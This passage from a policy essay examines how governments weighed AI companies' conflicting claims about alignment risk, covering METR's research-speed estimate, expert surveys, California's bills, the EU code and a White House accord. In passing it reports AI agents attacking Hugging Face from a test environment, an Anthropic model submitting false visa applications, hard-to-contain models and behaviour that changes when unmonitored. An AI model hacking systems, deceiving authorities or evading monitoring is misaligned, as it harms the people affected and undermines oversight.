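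The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmarks. Progress on it since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a subjective estimate.

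Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks both numbers could be right. Progress in AI comes from better software and from more computing power. If each had supplied half of the old rate of progress and computing power kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. (Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.) Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour *L* and experimental computing *C* matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

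√(*L* × *C*).

With *C* fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra then raises the figure to roughly ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner. The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour's exponent were a third instead of a half, tripling the rate would take 27 times as much labour. The calculation makes the polls look less absurd, but METR was right to treat them as very loose evidence.

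Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but admitted that they made the work harder to check.

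People also disagree about how far to trust METR's judgement. The companies it studies supply it with access and tokens, the units of text they charge customers for. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the independence of evaluation. In this case, though, METR does not seem to have expected its conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

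METR studied the speed of research for 11 weeks with internal data, and its findings support one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown, the speed of progress. They don't address how hard alignment is. METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but described that review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, so METR mostly had to take the company's evidence as given. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

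### What the companies' own staff think

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs, who have seen more than any evaluator, published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later.

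Signing the letter was hardly dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and SmarterX, an AI consultancy, noted that both companies officially backed it. The letter's request for the means to slow down was also mild, since someone who thinks alignment will probably be easy could still want them as insurance. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

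Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, also signed. Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg said publicly that labs did not need a joint slowdown. The two positions are compatible if Zhao wants the tools only for an emergency. But Zhao had asked the government to prepare for something that Zuckerberg then argued was unnecessary, which is a reason not to treat Zuckerberg's posts as the settled opinion of Meta's researchers.

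Petitions are weak evidence of what the people who didn't sign think. The labs employ many thousands of people, and there is no count of those who read the letter and declined, or who kept quiet to protect their careers. Jacob Coxon's decision to quit Anthropic and call for a pause is also weak evidence of what other employees think. He very probably meant it, because resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, particularly at a company about to sell shares to the public. But in a workforce of that size, somebody would probably resign in alarm even if alignment were fairly easy.

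There is also no count of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who think their strongest internal models are unsafe to release. Axios wrote only of "many" in its November report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, though it added that the models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some of the worried employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training. If people who work with the same models can't agree on whether engineers can fix them, giving officials access to the models would not by itself tell them how hard alignment is.

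### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. They replied in the autumn of 2023, and the response rate was about 15%. Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", they gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of about 16%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

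The answers depended on the wording. Another randomly chosen group of respondents got nearly the same question, but it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference of a few percentage points between two people's estimates therefore means very little.

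Grace and colleagues also described the alignment problem to respondents and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI, which is close to the question that divides Meta and Anthropic. About 57% said it was harder or much harder. A small majority called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents as a group did not think that working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems. Most of these researchers would presumably think Zuckerberg is too confident in expecting customer demand to solve alignment. But "harder than other problems in AI" could mean many different levels of difficulty, and AI has since solved many problems that looked hard in 2023.

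Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gather resources.

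The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations, and 111 people is a small sample.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which Ezra Karger and colleagues paid AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to debate for months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debates barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The superforecasters' record consists mostly of questions that resolve within a year or two, so it may not qualify them to judge the rest of the century.

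For a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute chose 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. On very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, which METR's measurements bear on directly.

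The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in the AI industry. In its first results, individuals disagreed widely, but the industry's experts did not differ systematically from the rest. This is some evidence against the theory that working for an AI company determines what people forecast, though the early questions were mostly about AI progress and its effects, not about whether alignment will succeed.

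The second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. It recorded the same division over loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others rate it as unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. They differ mainly about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will behave and how people will use them. The report found more agreement about the present, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. It came out five months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the surveys are older still.

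Researchers without a frontier model to sell disagree at least as much as the companies do. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Zuckerberg has not offered a figure. The two groups in Rosenberg's project ended up with estimates more than 160 times apart. The project had picked them because they disagreed, but the range of answers in the AI Impacts survey is also wide enough to include both Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and the view that the danger is negligible. Commercial interest may influence what Meta and Anthropic say, but well-informed people can disagree this much without it.

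Experts are therefore divided on the size of the risk, as an official who heard both Amodei and Zuckerberg might conclude. There is more agreement that the risk should be taken seriously, since large majorities in both Field's survey and the AI Impacts survey wanted researchers to pay attention to safety. In 2023, opinion leaned towards alignment being a hard problem, though a large minority did not think it harder than other problems in AI.

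Rosenberg's participants also looked for a future event that would bring the two camps closer. Their best candidate was a finding by METR or a similar group, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected it to close only a small part of the gap. METR concluded in early 2026 that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not robust ones, which falls short of that finding. It had planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

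## How officials have decided between the companies

Officials in California, Brussels and Washington have had to decide what to do about frontier AI without knowing how hard alignment is, and each time the companies gave them contradictory advice. California's governor vetoed one bill and signed a weaker one a year later. The European Commission kept to its timetable although Meta objected. A year after the Californian law was signed, President Trump signed a voluntary pledge that Zuckerberg had drafted.

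### California

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage.

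In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It didn't want the state to penalise developers before any harm had occurred, and it opposed a new agency that would have overseen their safety plans. It preferred to let each developer write its own plan and have courts consider the plan's quality if a catastrophe followed. (Its 2026 draft bill, which limited the government to imminent dangers, reflects a similar preference.)

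OpenAI opposed the bill in August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that frontier models should be regulated by federal law. Meta warned that developers would stop publishing open weights if the law held them responsible for what other people did with a model. These letters contained a lot of information about which rules each company wanted but very little about how hard alignment is.

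Officials could check some of the companies' claims against the text of the bill. Wiener pointed out that SB 1047 covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, so a developer could not escape the bill by moving to Texas. Officials had less evidence for judging the scientific claims, since no state agency had examined a frontier model. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs asked the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it.

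Legislators adopted several of Anthropic's amendments, including one that removed the agency, and passed the bill by a wide margin. Newsom vetoed it, though he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. Smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

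The point about small models is a reason to pass a broader law, which none of the bill's opponents in the industry wanted. Newsom's wish for better evidence is easier to defend. But most of that evidence was inside the companies, and the audits in SB 1047 would have revealed some of it.

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help the state work out its policy. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up in which Andreessen's firm had invested, so the group's conclusions are more persuasive where they went against her earlier position.

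In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended ways to get evidence from the companies but did not try to settle which of them was right about the danger. It recommended published safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents to the government. The group also noted that evidence on biological and similar weapons, and on loss of control, had grown since its March draft.

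Wiener put much of this into SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI wanted the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

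Companies that had fought over SB 1047 could accept SB 53 partly because it demands much less. SB 53 requires a developer only to do what it has promised in a framework that it writes itself, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. If Meta sets a pass mark of 40% on a test of honesty, the state can fine Meta for ignoring the mark but not for choosing it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Before the final vote, Wiener also removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53.

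The law has still given officials and outsiders documents they did not have before, including a Meta framework that covers loss of control. The law is less useful for incidents in which nobody gets hurt. Anthropic's false visa applications probably fell outside its definition of a critical safety incident, although officials judging how well developers control their models would want to know about them.

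### The European Union

The European Union had decided to regulate AI before the companies disagreed about how it should. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The remaining question was how developers could show that they complied.

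Officials responded with a voluntary code of practice. Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, wrote it with comments from about 1,000 participants, many of them from industry. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The experts had no more access to unreleased models than California's academics did, so they wrote rules about what companies must find out and report.

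The day after the code came out in July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would sign, and Anthropic followed ten days later. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had asked for a two-year delay to parts of the law.

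Kaplan gave law and competitiveness as the reasons for Meta's refusal, and didn't argue that the systemic risks were unreal. Because Meta rejected all three chapters, its refusal doesn't show what it thought of the one on safety. Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two as harmful to innovation, so the Commission knew which duties it accepted.

The Commission did not have to decide whether Meta or Anthropic was right about alignment, because the Act binds both of them. It refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models, though it later proposed postponing those for high-risk uses of AI. Developers who signed the code could show compliance by following it. The others had to show compliance another way, and the Commission suggested they compare their measures with the code and explain any gaps. It also warned them to expect more requests for information, since it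 would know less about how they worked.

This leaves it to the company that dissents to explain why. Meta's April 2026 framework at least partly covers three of the four risks in the code, but not harmful manipulation. If Meta uses the comparison that the Commission suggested, it will have to explain the omission. It may have a good explanation, and officials can ask for it without first judging how dangerous Meta's models are.

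The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If Meta's revenue in every quarter matched its third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $7.8 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

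Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use these powers well. The events of 2026 also exposed a weakness in the Act. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, but much less clearly to models that the company uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment.

### Washington

In March 2026, months before Amodei asked for a slowdown, the White House proposed overriding state AI laws and creating no new regulators, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June, Trump moved some way towards oversight by signing an order under which the government could examine powerful models before their release. The order allowed 30 days for each review, down from 90 in a draft. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, said Trump had put off signing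 the stricter version after objections from industry, including from Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order.

By early September the administration was considering two models for a regulator. Industry would have run both, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. She also noted that every binding review Washington had proposed had become voluntary, and that Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the latest plan.

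The companies that wanted federal rules disagreed about what those rules should be. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI published a long statement in favour of mandatory national safety requirements shortly before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning about catastrophe, but they took different sides on bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, the one negotiation that might have produced a law. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would end in the industry policing itself.

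Officials knew much more about misbehaving models than Newsom had in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed or confirmed break-ins, and OpenAI had warned federal agencies about its agents' conduct on the agencies' websites. On the day of the White House meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Officials did not yet know about Anthropic's visa applications.

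Trump rejected the warnings without disputing this evidence. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology, saying that AI was producing growth, that America was "leading by a lot", and that there would be no second place in the race with China, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these reasons depends on how hard alignment is. The size of America's lead could also support the opposite policy, as it did for Altman in 2015.

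The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of leading AI companies, took about a week to arrange. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch where the executives agreed to it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

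Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk signed, as did Brockman for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch but did not sign. The page-long text commits companies to internal controls, an outside auditor who checks whether those controls work, and a board committee that reads the auditor's findings. The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. A company with lax controls would pass the audit if the controls worked as designed. The text has no penalties or timetable, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

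Amodei and Brockman signed the accord, but this does not show that they had come to agree with Zuckerberg. They would have lost influence by refusing, and they could still ask for a law after signing. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Sacks, by contrast, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

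The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang and other executives had privately asked Amodei that day why he spoke in such extreme terms about the models and their risks. The fullest summary is in *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They spoke in the Roosevelt Room, where a small group of executives and White House aides was settling the accord's wording. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest with the public about what models can do. When he had raised safety concerns over lunch, Zuckerberg had replied that the best solution was for the whole industry to carry out the principles.

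The Journal relied on unnamed people, and Stan (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* that The Next Web had not verified the account. If the account is accurate, rival companies questioned each other in front of officials, a rare event and one recommended in the theory of biased advisers. But the questions to Amodei were about his tone. Officials would have learned more if Huang had asked which test results justified the warnings, or if Amodei had asked Zuckerberg what Meta found while it delayed Muse.

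The accord did not set up the industry-run regulator that the White House had been considering. Daws (2026) wrote a week later, in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might still let companies establish one. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in early October to follow up on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI.

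At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is close to the question that divides the companies. Sacks co-chairs the council and has already called Amodei's legislative plan regulatory capture. The task force's members discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they assigned one of its leaders to build a system for labs to report breaches and similar incidents.

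By then, officials were losing patience with the companies that warned about AI risk. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported their complaints on 24 October. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, had written to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis found it hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans than the AI industry. An administration official said of Anthropic's late disclosure, "They were hiding the ball." Democrats complained more about the companies' motives. Representative Ro Khanna told Curi and Fried (2026), in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage*, that he had been willing to work with OpenAI but lost trust in it after the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's withdrawal from a hearing.

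Some of this criticism is justified, especially the complaint that companies welcome regulation in general but become unhelpful when legislators get to the details. But officials who punish alarming statements will probably hear fewer of them, whether or not the danger has changed. They should then give more weight to the warnings they still receive, because the companies issuing them have accepted political damage, and less weight to silence as a sign that the danger is low.

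The task force has since changed its approach to disclosure. In October its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. It now urges agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. American aviation regulators have done something similar since the 1970s, waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Limiting liability weakens one of Zuckerberg's two reasons for trusting labs to police themselves, so regulators need to use the information they get in return.

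Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In September, Khanna said of OpenAI that "we will get them once I'm chair of the committee," and he has proposed a law requiring a "kill switch". The new majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent, so it may soon be able to obtain internal documents about the incidents. To pass a law, it will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

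### The methods compared

Officials in these cases used six methods, often several at once. The quickest was to let a company they trusted write the text. Wiener took amendments from Anthropic, and Trump took a draft from Zuckerberg. Companies' drafts are practical because companies know which rules labs can carry out. But an official may trust a company for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. 凤凰网 mentions that Meta settled a lawsuit with Trump, dropped its fact-checking programme and hired executives he liked. These moves may explain why the White House listened to Zuckerberg, but they don't show whether customers' demands will solve alignment.

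Discounting what every company says protects officials from self-serving warnings and reassurances. Khanna told Curi that "you cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." But this approach also disregards admissions that go against a company's own interest, which can be strong evidence. Ignoring every company also leaves existing law in place, which suits any company that wants no new rules.

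Independent experts did best at finding a question that officials could answer. California's expert report and the European code both addressed what evidence developers should have to produce, instead of ranking the companies' claims. But this approach is slow. California's experts took almost nine months to report, and the law that followed took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. Officials also choose the experts. Newsom appointed a known opponent of the bill as one of his three, and the White House is relying on a council that Sacks helps to lead. His role would make the council more convincing if it found that loss of control is a serious danger, and less convincing if its report were reassuring.

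Compulsory documents let officials compare what a company promised with what it did. When these documents fail, it is usually because companies write whatever satisfies the law. Officials may also miss what a document leaves out. METR noticed the omissions in Anthropic's August risk report only because it had also read a private version. California requires companies to publish, but has no comparable team to look for omissions.

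Governments can test the companies' models themselves. In 2025 the American testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a way to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Its British counterpart has the staff to tell a prime minister that current safety methods have significant limitations. But both institutes depend on the companies' cooperation. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading labs had not given the British institute access to their new models before release, although they had agreed in November 2023 to let governments test them.

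Testing also takes longer than officials tend to allow. METR needed 11 weeks to estimate how fast research was going at a single company, and the June order allows 30 days to review a model. In that time a good team can find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but is much less likely to find out whether it behaves differently when it doesn't detect monitoring. A review before release also comes too late for a model that escapes during training.

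Leaving safety to industry puts the people who know most about it in charge, and it can win broad agreement quickly. Six companies that disagree about almost everything else signed the accord in one afternoon. Dessein's result supports this method if the companies' interests are close enough to the public's, but officials have no way of noticing when the method stops working. On the day Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", the State Department did not know that its visa system contained 20 false applications from an Anthropic model.

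The methods work better together, since testers can use the documents to decide where to look and the tests to check whether the documents are accurate. The European Commission is the only one of the three governments that can require companies both to hand over documents and to allow tests, but it has not had time to show that it can hire people who know what to ask for.

### Whether the disagreement caused delay

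If disagreement among the companies causes governments to delay, they should act faster when the companies agree. The positions of the three companies on each measure give some idea of whether they do:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as amended | Benefits probably outweigh costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Wanted European or federal commitments to count as compliance | Called it a positive step |
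| European code | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| White House accord | Signed | Signed | Drafted and signed |

In California, the companies' disagreement probably caused some of the delay. Newsom vetoed the bill that divided them and later signed SB 53, which didn't. But he never gave their disagreement as a reason, and he might have cared more that SB 53 was cheaper for the state's industry. In Europe, Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice caused no delay, because the law already specified when its rules would take effect. The code came out more than two months late, but that was before Meta refused to sign.

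In Washington, the companies' disagreement looks more like an excuse for inaction than a cause of it, and officials hardly used it. Trump made his remark about a conspiracy the day before Zuckerberg published his reply to Amodei. On the same day, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged a federal consensus almost unimaginable that year. Gold and Wu found that Congress lacked a consensus just when the heads of several AI companies seemed to have reached one. The president's allies argued, in Curi and Fried's summary, that if the industry is alarmed, it should regulate itself. They did not argue that the experts were divided.

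Congress has also failed to act on issues where AI companies' views on alignment were irrelevant. ABC News cites a children's online safety bill that has repeatedly stalled and a 2024 report by a bipartisan Senate group on AI that led to little. Senator Rick Scott questioned the expectation that Congress would deal with AI by asking whether it had managed to pass a budget. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive.

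Zuckerberg may still have made it easier for Trump to do little. He had reportedly called the president about a regulator by early September, so his private lobbying began before the public quarrel. He and Huang gave the White House an industry-backed alternative to what Amodei wanted. If every leading lab had demanded a binding law, Trump could still have refused, but he would have had no accord to present outside the West Wing.

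Officials who wait for the companies to agree will also tend to get weak rules. The three companies disagreed most about a bill that would have made them answerable for catastrophes, and least about a pledge without penalties. Any of them can block agreement, so the least willing company in effect sets the terms. Officials can avoid this by setting a deadline and deciding in advance what will happen if the companies still disagree by then, which is roughly what the European Union did.

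Three cases are too few to establish which method works best. Each government used several methods and had different powers, so the European Union may have got past Meta's refusal because of its legal authority more than its choice of experts. The cases also influenced one another. The European code came out while California's legislators were still working on SB 53, and OpenAI asked the state to accept the code in place of state rules. Most importantly, nobody yet knows whether the decisions were right. Newsom's veto may have spared California some needless audits or deprived it of more than a year of evidence, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be.
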